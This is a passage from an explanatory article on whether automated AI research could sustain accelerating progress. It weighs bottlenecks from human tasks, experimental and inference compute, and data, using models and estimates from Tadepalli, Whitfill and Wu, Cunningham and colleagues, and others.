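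Reorganising the work can raise the ceiling further. If researchers now check every experimental result, they could leave the routine ones to AI systems and check only the surprising ones. If this cuts the human share of the work from 10 to 5 per cent, the ceiling doubles from 10 to 20 when σ is near zero, and quadruples from 100 to 400 when σ is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti allow for such changes by treating them as new procedures for old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, but they have replaced hand tools with an ox and plough, and later with satellite-guided tractors.

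Coey expects companies to aim their inventions at the tasks that hold them back, because improving those tasks is worth the most. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, in which growth accelerates only slowly, instead assume that new ideas raise productivity across all tasks. Coey admits that suggesting such changes to a model is much easier than building a model that includes them.

A strong incentive to automate a task does not guarantee that anyone can do it. Employers already have good reason to automate expensive human work, yet Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep running kindergarten classes and rewiring old buildings for at least several decades. Most AI research happens on computers, so it faces fewer physical obstacles. Its remaining human tasks could still be hard to automate if nobody can specify what good work looks like.

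## Must every major bottleneck be overcome for acceleration to last?

AI progress can keep accelerating while a bottleneck remains, as long as the limit that bottleneck places on research rises fast enough. For example, if people must still do part of the work, acceleration can last if their part keeps shrinking quickly. If their part stops shrinking, or shrinks too slowly, progress eventually slows, no matter how fast the AI systems improve.

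### The argument for a stall

The argument against a lasting acceleration combines weak links with diminishing returns. It has four premises:

1. AI research needs several inputs, such as human judgement, AI labour and compute for experiments, and these inputs are complements.
2. AI progress increases some of them but leaves at least one fixed.
3. As the other inputs become plentiful, adding more of them raises research output less and less, so the fixed input comes to set the pace.
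4. Improvements keep getting harder to find, so progress slows if research output stops growing.

AI progress therefore cannot keep accelerating unless AI also relieves the shortage of the fixed input. The same reasoning applies to any input essential to research, so every such bottleneck must be overcome.

A company that has automated 90 per cent of its research tasks, with σ at 0.5, illustrates the third premise. If its AI labour is ten times its human staff, hiring one per cent more people raises research output by about 0.1 per cent. If its AI labour is a thousand times its human staff, hiring one per cent more people raises output by about 0.9 per cent, while adding one per cent more AI labour raises it by less than 0.1 per cent.

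Compute could also be the fixed input. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats compute bottlenecks as one of the strongest objections to a software-driven takeoff. If progress requires large experiments, a company might at some point be unable to speed up further without more chips.

Nathan Lambert gives a looser version of the argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He lists three assumptions behind recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing better models, each generation brings a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three, so that in retrospect progress will look closer to linear than exponential. The third assumption is stricter than it needs to be, because a loop can lose some efficiency and still accelerate. If the return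 to research is 1.5 and friction reduces it by a fifth, it is still 1.2, above the threshold of one. Friction stops the acceleration only if it is large enough or keeps growing.

The argument also allows for a temporary acceleration. Tadepalli counts an acceleration as lasting only if each further doubling of the level of technology raises the growth rate by at least some minimum percentage, with human staff and chips held fixed. A company that worked twelve times as fast for a year and then slowed down would not meet this definition.

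Much of the dispute concerns the second premise. AI progress can reduce the share of research that needs human researchers, even though it does not add more of them.

### Two conditions for a lasting acceleration

In Tadepalli's model, the automated share of research can grow as AI improves. The company in the model has a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of inference compute, Z. The variable A is the overall level of AI technology, which is broader than algorithmic efficiency and has no natural unit. Raising A helps research in two ways.

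Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI systems can do. Efficiency, ν, is the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Multiplying ν by the amount of inference compute, Z, gives AI labour, X.

These definitions differ from ordinary usage. If a new AI system writes better code than the old one with the same compute, this counts as a gain in efficiency, because AI systems could already write code. Capability rises only when AI systems become able to do a task that previously needed a person.

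Both quantities depend on A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

X = cZ × A^η

A one per cent rise in A increases AI labour by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. The constant c sets the starting level of efficiency. The human share never reaches zero. If μ is 0.6, for example, each tenfold rise in A shrinks it to a quarter of its previous size.

Research output, R, follows the formula for partly automated research. In the Jones equation, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ / A^β, so acceleration lasts only as long as R^λ grows faster than A^β.

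The formula limits R both to the total supply of labour, L + X, and to the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks, L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)). Substituting A^(−μ) for 1 − α turns this ceiling into L × A^(μ/(1−σ)), so it rises as technology improves. In the long run, R grows as fast as the slower of the two limits. Acceleration therefore lasts only if both of these conditions hold:

λη > β (efficiency)

λμ > (1−σ)β (capability)

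Tadepalli proves that the two conditions together are also sufficient, so acceleration lasts if the efficiency return and the capability return to research are both above one. The efficiency return, λη/β, is the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability return, λμ/((1−σ)β), is the number of times the human ceiling doubles for the same increase in effort.

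Very fast progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow automation, because the extra AI labour cannot do the tasks that still need people.

Fast automation cannot make up for slow progress in efficiency either. A company might have 100 researchers and enough inference compute to supply AI labour equal to another 1,000. If its AI systems become able to do every research task but do not become more efficient, the company's output is still at most that of 1,100 researchers, because automating more tasks does not increase the number of AI systems it can run. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, since they increase the number of automated researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run.

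The capability condition is easier to meet when tasks can replace one another well. At a σ of 0.8, μ needs to be only a fifth as large as when research requires its tasks in fixed proportions.

### Three examples

Suppose λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5. Acceleration then lasts if η is above 1 and μ is above 0.5. The table shows the growth rate of technology at three companies, as a multiple of its starting value. Each company starts at A = 1 with no tasks automated and enough inference compute to supply as much AI labour as its human staff.

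| η | μ | Growth rate at A = 10 | At A = 100 | At A = 1,000 | Tasks automated at A = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 75 per cent |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.24 | 2.06 | 3.55 | 98.4 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 98.4 per cent |

With η at 1.5 and μ at 0.2, AI labour grows quickly but automation lags. When A reaches 1,000, the company has more than 31,000 times as much AI labour as human labour. But a quarter of the tasks still require people, which limits research output to about 16 times what the staff could produce alone. By then each improvement is 1,000 times as hard to find, so progress has nearly stopped.

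Raising μ to 0.6 reverses the outcome, and the acceleration continues even though automation never reaches 100 per cent. At A = 1,000, people are needed for only 1.6 per cent of tasks, research output is about 3,500 times what the staff could produce alone, and the growth rate is still rising. Even at A = 1,000,000, people would be needed for about one task in 4,000.

With η at 0.8 and μ at 0.6, automation proceeds just as far, but there is too little AI labour to use it. At A = 1,000, the human tasks would allow nearly 4,000 times the output the staff could produce alone, but the company's AI labour is only about 250 times its staff. Growth rises by about 3 per cent at first and then declines.

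The successful example shows why full automation is not necessary. Aghion and colleagues emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In Tadepalli's model, some tasks still need people at every level of technology, but any given task can eventually be automated, and people can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

This result depends on μ staying constant. Each tenfold rise in A has to remove the same fraction of the remaining human work, whether people still do half the tasks or one in a thousand. The last few tasks could be much harder to automate than the earlier ones. If AI systems never learned to do them, μ would fall to zero and the capability condition would fail.

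The process could still accelerate for some time before that happened. If automation stops at 90 per cent in an otherwise similar company with η at 1.5, and AI labour starts at nine times the human staff, the growth rate rises by about 22 per cent and then declines. By the time technology reaches 100 times its starting level, it is growing at only a tenth of its starting rate. If automation stops at 99 per cent and AI labour starts at 99 times the staff, the growth rate rises about 2.5-fold before it declines. A small set of permanently human tasks can therefore prevent lasting acceleration but still allow a large burst of growth.

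### What recent data imply

Nobody can observe η, μ and β directly, because technology has no natural unit. Tadepalli shows that the two returns can nevertheless be estimated by comparing how fast efficiency and automation have improved with how fast research effort has grown. The comparison uses these inputs:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI efficiency on a fixed task | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
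| Growth of research staff | 2.4-fold a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Growth of the 50 per cent time horizon | 6.9-fold a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| How quickly long tasks become rarer (k) | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. These are 92 and 86 per cent a year, continuously compounded, so the return is 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52). At 1.07, doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed for steady progress. Lowering the return by about 6 per cent would reduce it to the threshold of 1.

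The figure for efficiency combines four estimates that disagree widely. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the falling cost of running open-weight models (models that anyone can download) at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. Adjusted for better hardware, that cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Three estimates of training efficiency share the other half equally. In two of them, one for language models and one for image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every eight or nine months. The third counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale, and its total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 2.6-fold.

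The efficiency return depends heavily on which of these estimates is used. It would be about 1.36 with the science-test estimate alone and about 0.1 with the estimate of scale-independent improvements. The central return would fall to 0.8 if the measure of research effort included the growth of experimental compute as well as staff.

The capability return is harder to estimate because there is no complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli therefore ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that AI systems can do every task shorter than their time horizon and none longer. He then estimates how research time is spread across tasks of different lengths. With k at 1.31, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. Only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons counts towards a software-driven acceleration, because the rest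 came from more training compute.

These inputs give a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Each doubling of cumulative research effort shrinks the human share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the ceiling on research output about 11-fold. The result does not depend on high substitutability alone, since the return would still be about 1.35 if σ were zero and the other inputs kept their central values. But it would fall to about 0.54 if both σ and k were at the bottom of their ranges.

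The estimate of k rests on little evidence. It comes from METR's timings of people doing 96 tasks, only 15 of which took more than four hours and none more than 18.5. Fitting only the data from one hour upwards gives 0.52, the lowest value in the range. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much research. The calculation accounts for difficulty only through task length, so it leaves out short decisions that AI systems handle badly, such as which of two unpromising projects to cancel.

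Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in the table. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of draws, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. The efficiency return was smaller than the capability return in 80 per cent of draws. The median capability return was 2.01, lower than the central estimate, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their central values than above them.

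The 49 per cent is the share of combinations that satisfy both conditions, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on the ranges and weights that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did, so giving more weight to the slow estimates could lower the figure substantially. The data also cover different periods. Staff growth is measured mostly over the years since late 2022, but the science-test estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

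The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more reliable, because it depends only on which return is smaller. For example, an error in the estimated growth of research staff changes both returns by the same proportion, so the smaller return is still the smaller one.

The model also leaves out experimental and training compute. If either is a necessary input that software progress cannot make more productive, acceleration depends on another condition, which was not included in the 200,000 draws. Other omissions could make acceleration more likely. AI systems with better judgement than any human researcher might find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would, but the model treats such judgement only as greater efficiency on an existing task. And if AI research became fully automated, the human ceiling would disappear.

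### Growth spurts

In Tadepalli's model, automation advances smoothly across all research tasks. AI might instead greatly improve one part of AI development while leaving another part unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, an acceleration that looks self-sustaining at first but later stops.

They consider two processes that are both needed to produce a model and whose compute costs add up. Overall efficiency, A, then depends on the efficiencies of the two processes, A1 and A2:

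1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI helps to improve A2, while A1 stays fixed. Suppose A2 uses 80 of every 100 units of compute at the start and A1 uses the other 20. Making A2 ten times as efficient reduces the total compute from 100 units to 28, so overall efficiency rises about 3.6-fold. Making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total to 20.8 units, a 4.8-fold gain. Overall efficiency can never rise more than fivefold, because A1 still uses 20 units.

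The feedback loop weakens as A2 improves. At first, a one per cent improvement in A2 raises overall efficiency by 0.8 per cent. After A2 has improved tenfold, a further one per cent improvement raises it by only about 0.3 per cent, and after a hundredfold improvement, by about 0.04 per cent. Overall efficiency determines how capable the next AI researchers are, so each improvement in A2 also does less than the last to speed up the search for the next one. The growth rate can rise at first, when most of the cost lies in the process that AI can improve, but it must eventually fall.

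Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model development more than others. They expect larger gains on work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than on work that takes many resources to check, such as designing a new architecture.

Acceleration could resume after a spurt ends. If AI systems became able to improve A1 after progress on A2 had stalled, the loop would strengthen again. AI could then progress in bursts separated by slower periods, and the long-run trend would depend on how soon AI became able to help with each new bottleneck.

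The model also makes current trends harder to interpret, because a company's algorithmic efficiency could grow faster each quarter even during a temporary spurt. The share of the company's costs that comes from processes AI has not improved would be better evidence. If that share is rising steadily, the acceleration is likely to fade unless AI starts to improve those processes too.

### When the claim is true

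Acceleration can last even if some major bottlenecks are never removed. In the example with μ at 0.6, people remain necessary at every stage, but progress still accelerates because their share of the work shrinks fast enough. Chan and colleagues also think an intelligence explosion could happen even if some tasks stay hard to automate, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough. They rely on a model of software and hardware research by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, and point out that we lack data on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

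The claim also fails if inputs can replace each other well. Suppose σ is 1 and AI systems do a fixed 90 per cent of tasks. A tenfold increase in AI labour then raises research output nearly eightfold, and the next tenfold increase does the same, so output has no ceiling. With λ and β at 1 and η at 1.5, progress accelerates indefinitely even though people always do the other tenth of the tasks and the company never hires anyone. Nobody knows whether AI research resembles this case. Tadepalli notes that there is no estimate of σ for AI research tasks, and he takes his range from economic models and indirect evidence.

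If "major" means "able to stop the acceleration", the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing. Testing it requires a way to identify a major bottleneck without knowing whether it will stop progress. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) quotes a definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo that could work. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of work on that task or the value of one more unit of that work also grows without limit. By this definition, the human tasks in the example with σ at 1 are a bottleneck, because an extra researcher becomes ever more valuable as AI labour grows. Progress in that example still keeps accelerating, so the claim is false for at least some bottlenecks.

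Time is another bottleneck that may never go away. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation times (the lengths of successive cycles of the loop) have a finite sum and the gains add up without limit. Far exceeding one requirement doesn't make up for missing the other. For example, if the nth generation takes 1/n years, capability always stays finite, even if each generation multiplies it by an enormous number. But if the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years, capability passes every finite level by a fixed date, even if the gains shrink in proportion to 1/n.

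A minimum generation time therefore rules out literal infinity, but not lasting acceleration. Suppose every generation takes six months, and efficiency doubles in the first, quadruples in the second and rises eightfold in the third. After 18 months, efficiency is 64 times its starting level and its growth rate is still rising. In Tadepalli's model, improvements feed back into research without delay, so any lasting acceleration also reaches infinity in finite time.

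A bottleneck matters to the feedback loop only if it limits research on AI itself. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. A shortage of medical data could keep AI systems poor at diagnosis for years without slowing their work on more efficient training methods. AI research might therefore accelerate while many other uses of AI advance slowly.

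A version of the claim that meets these objections is that acceleration lasts only if, for every input that research cannot do without, the limit that input sets on research output more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Human work meets this condition in 85 per cent of Tadepalli's draws, which makes it a less likely obstacle than the supply of AI labour, though the estimate assumes that progress on the hardest tasks will be as steady as it was on earlier ones. Experimental compute could be a more serious obstacle than either, because better AI reduces the share of research that people have to do but may not reduce the number of chips that researchers need to test their ideas.

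## Could a shortage of computing power stop the acceleration?

With a fixed stock of chips, AI progress could slow even if AI systems did all the research, because they would need chips to test their ideas as well as to run. The outcome depends largely on how well extra thinking can make up for fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to measure this at AI companies, and their two methods gave opposite answers.

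### How companies divide their chips

Tadepalli's two conditions for lasting acceleration cover only the chips that run AI researchers, but a company also needs chips for experiments and for training new models. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Experiments here include any training that did not directly affect a publicly released model, so they would include training a large model that the company abandoned. Two studies from 2026 estimate similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of language models.

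These ratios suggest that companies have found experiments well worth their cost. But they made these choices when highly paid people did most of the thinking. If AI systems can do that thinking cheaply, a company might gain more from planning each experiment carefully than from running more of them.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. A software-driven takeoff would have to happen without that growth or proceed much faster than it.

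### Why automated researchers might have to wait

Suppose a company sets aside 100,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 1,000 of them for a week. The company can run 100 experiments a week. With 1,000 human researchers, ten people share each experiment, while with a million AI researchers, 10,000 share each one. The AI researchers can discuss an experiment's design at great length, but at some point they need the result before more thinking is useful.

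Whitfill and Wu put this into the Jones equation by splitting research effort into two inputs:

dA/dt = θ × F(K, L)^λ × A^(1−β)

K is experimental compute, L is labour (people and AI systems together), and F combines the two into research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ, now measures how easily labour can replace compute, rather than how easily one research task can replace another. With K fixed and all research automated, there are three cases:

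- If σ is above one, enough labour can make up for the missing compute, and progress accelerates if the return to research, r, is above one.
- If σ is exactly one, extra labour always helps, but less. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1/(1−γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research effort. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, r must be above three, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
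- If σ is below one, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers the company runs. Progress then accelerates without limit only if improvements get easier to find as efficiency rises. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since a fixed human staff could then produce an explosion on its own.

Even in the last case, the limit on research effort may be high. With unlimited AI labour, research effort can rise to γ^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level. The table gives this multiple for two values of γ.

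| σ between labour and compute | Compute has two-thirds of the weight | Compute has one-third of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 5.1 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 38 | about 20,000 |

If σ is 0.5, a million AI researchers would barely speed up research at a company that already spends most of its research budget on compute, but if σ is 0.9, they could produce a large burst of progress before the shortage of chips slowed them down.

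### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method uses the fall in the price of compute relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute will respond by buying much more compute per researcher. If the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher rises about sixfold at a σ of 2.6, doubles at a σ of 1 and stays the same at a σ of 0. They assume that companies choose the cheapest mix of the two inputs, and that AI systems did none of the research before 2025.

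The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business database, and include employees who do no research. Wages come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's history and for OpenAI's early years, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu priced compute at the rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

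The figures for experimental compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu divided Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute by three, because The Information, a news outlet, had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two figures may rest on different definitions of research and training. Because the method uses only changes over time, an error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio shifted as the companies grew.

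In the first version of the analysis, research effort depends on labour and total experimental compute. This gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour can easily replace compute.

In the second version, useful experiments have to grow with the models that companies release. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Research effort therefore depends on the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to experimental compute divided by training compute. The estimated σ in this version is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

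In both versions, wages fell as a share of research spending. In the first, companies shifted their spending towards compute as it became cheaper, which makes sense if compute can replace labour. In the second, companies were buying near-frontier experiments, whose price rose faster than wages because training runs grew so much. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on these experiments, which makes sense if they could not do without them.

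Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, and it drops from 2.58 to −0.10. In the second, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, because experimental compute is always a third of training compute in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version's estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied.

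The second estimate never rises much above zero in Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks. The first is less stable, dropping to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but by their theory a σ of 0.89 means that compute eventually limits progress. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, research effort could rise a little under 30-fold before reaching that limit. The standard error is 0.10, so σ could also be slightly above one, and this check is compatible with either outcome.

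Both estimates of σ, like those of r, describe human research, and they might not hold if AI labour became thousands of times more plentiful.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They take the limited data to suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do. If the stock of chips were frozen, training runs would stop growing and near-frontier experiments would stop needing more compute, but the company could still run only the same number each year. With σ near zero, that would keep research effort constant, and progress would slow as improvements became harder to find.

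### Getting more from each experiment

A paper by Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, lists several ways around a shortage of experimental compute. Researchers might extrapolate better from small experiments, use better software to reduce the compute each experiment needs, switch to less compute-intensive approaches, or find improvements that need no experiments.

Extrapolation from small experiments would help most if σ is near zero. Whitfill and Wu represent this extrapolation by a multiplier, x. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000, and the same chips support 1,000 times as many useful experiments. But a fixed x, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion, so x has to keep growing for acceleration to last. If λ and β are both 1, experiments must shrink by more than half each time efficiency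 doubles. After ten doublings, experiments that began at a thousandth of frontier scale would have to be smaller than a millionth. The extrapolation argument therefore assumes that AI systems will keep getting better at extrapolating, not just that they will start out better at it than people.

Researchers already extrapolate a long way using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and compute. One of Chan and colleagues' examples, the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, also shows how small experiments can mislead. Kaplan's team recommended using most additional compute for larger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, a result known as "Chinchilla scaling". Later researchers traced the earlier error partly to the small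 size of Kaplan's models, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, at the scale of 2023, the correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 for a developer who had followed the earlier advice.

Better algorithms relieve a shortage of computing power only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability, and don't have to keep testing their ideas on models close to the best. If an improvement halves the compute needed to reach a given capability, a company can train twice as many models of that capability. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this doesn't ease the shortage, because the same improvement also makes the frontier model better, and an experiment at a tenth of the frontier model's compute still needs just as much compute as before.

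More labour could also go into choosing experiments. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But if one idea in 20 succeeds, even perfect selection makes each experiment at most 20 times as productive. For further gains, the AI researchers would need to come up with better ideas.

Some improvements need hardly any compute for experiments. For example, a programmer who makes code run faster needs only a few chips to check that it still gives the same result. But such gains are more likely to bring a one-off speed-up than a lasting acceleration.

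### Experiments that could measure the limit

Ho and Whitfill propose assigning compute budgets to researchers at random, which would directly test how much compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which a company randomly varies both the labour and the experimental compute each team receives. They expect this to be expensive and suggest two cheaper alternatives. The company could vary AI labour instead of human labour, or it could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

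It would be hard to estimate σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can substitute for each other, from small changes in labour. If the two have equal weight, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33 per cent at a σ of 0.5 and by 47 per cent at a σ of 2.58, a difference that a manager could easily miss when guessing the effect. Multiplying labour by 100 raises research effort about twofold at the lower σ and 35-fold at the higher one. No company could hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI systems, so using AI labour could make the experiment more informative as well as cheaper. The result would apply only to work that those systems can already do.

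The trials would also have to include models of several sizes. A company that tested only small models could learn how labour and compute combine at that scale, but not whether useful experiments have to grow with frontier training runs. Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ on that second question.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Good ideas may also be of little use without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues studied which innovations made training language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated the total gain at about 22,000-fold.

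Gundlach and colleagues first removed well-known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the earlier LSTM design to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes the team did not test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76, far short of 22,000.

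The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes, the largest with 29 million adjustable parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. They estimated it at about 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017 and, by extrapolation, at more than 350-fold for those of 2023. In all, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, or nearly 12 doublings. About ten of those came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both of which bring larger gains in larger training runs.

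Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new discovery. Suppose a company trains the same design every year with ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its models would appear to gain about 63 per cent in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no gain when compared with an ordinary transformer. This kind of progress would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing.

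How much of past progress depended on scale is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on tiny models, so their figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation, and their study leaves out more recent advances such as reasoning models. They credited the transformer with 72 per cent of the total gain (measured in doublings). *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited it with only about 20 per cent and found no clear slowdown in algorithmic progress after the transformer appeared.

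Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme model to show what dependence on scale could mean for the feedback loop:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing, because the training runs are too small to make use of the better algorithms. AIs doing research could keep inventing better algorithms, but their successors would be no more capable than they are. Capability would rise only with more compute, and doubling T to 200 would raise it to 40,000. In the more usual model, C = A × T, better algorithms always raise capability, even when T is fixed.

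A company with a large stock of chips might still be far from this limit. Its training runs are already big, so it could immediately benefit from a new method that works best at large scale. In the extreme model, capability stalls only once A has caught up with T, and nobody knows how close today's algorithms are to that point. If final training runs take only a tenth of the company's research compute, it could also make one run up to ten times as large without buying chips, by suspending its experiments. It could do this only once, and it would learn little from experiments in the meantime.

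Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for Gundlach and colleagues' findings. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for algorithms that suit smaller runs. If chips became scarce for a long time, AI researchers could focus on making better use of smaller runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement might then still be possible, but it would need a different kind of progress from the kind that past efficiency figures mostly measure.

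### Chips for running AI researchers

AI systems that do research also take up chips that could run experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's inference compute could run millions of these AI researchers. They think it could generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate assumes that OpenAI uses all of its inference compute for AI researchers and none for its customers.

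Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of their research budgets companies spend on inference. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of a new family of models, that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100 per cent, it must have started below 1 per cent. OpenAI did not publish the current share, and it cautioned that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress. The share cannot keep growing this fast for long. If it were now 5 per cent, fewer than five more doublings would leave no chips for experiments.

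The best division of chips between AI researchers and experiments depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Suppose a company has automated all its research, labour and compute have equal weight, and σ is 0.5. It starts with half its chips running AI researchers and half running experiments. If the AI researchers become 100 times as efficient and the division stays the same, research effort only doubles. If the company instead moves chips to experiments until the AI researchers have about 9 per cent of them, research effort rises to 3.3 times its original level. Research effort cannot exceed four times that original level, however efficient the AI researchers become. If σ is above one, the company should give its AI researchers more chips as they improve.

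Data on how companies divide their chips could therefore help show which case is closer to the truth. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is not conclusive, because AI systems were also taking over coding that people used to do. A company would have given them more chips for that reason alone, whatever the value of σ.

Better software can directly relieve a shortage of inference compute. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the new models, autonomously made several of the improvements that let the company run its models more efficiently. Cunningham and colleagues treat such gains as a separate feedback loop, in which more efficient inference makes it possible to run more AI researchers, which improve both inference and training. In their model, adding this loop can produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if the loop through more capable models is too weak to do so alone.

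They think the extra loop is weak at present, citing a test that METR published in July 2026. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending on inference and experiments. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent speed-up, and the returns to spending on it diminished much more slowly. The test covered only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run. But if it is typical, agents run out of ideas before they run out of chips, and a company would gain more from improving its AI researchers than from running more of them.

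## Could a shortage of data stop the acceleration or confine it to a few fields?

A shortage of data seems more likely to confine an acceleration to a few fields than to stop it. AI systems can make much of the data they need to get better at AI research, because a program can often check the results quickly. In medicine or management, the most useful data comes from events outside the data centre, and these may take years. The evidence for both claims is mostly indirect.

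### What data does at each stage of training

Developers train a language model in stages that use different kinds of data. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (about 0.8 of an English word on average) in trillions of words, mostly from the internet. This teaches it languages, facts and programming.

Developers then train the model to imitate demonstrations. They pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose, according to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026).

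In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. A program can often check this, for instance by running tests on the model's code. An environment consists of a set of tasks, the setting in which the model attempts them, and the scoring rule. Some environments are near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon.

Forethought distinguishes three kinds of data shortage. A company may need more data of a kind it already has (quantity), better examples of the same skills (quality), or examples of skills missing from its data (coverage). A company with a million finished spreadsheets but no record of how analysts built them lacks coverage.

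### The supply of human text

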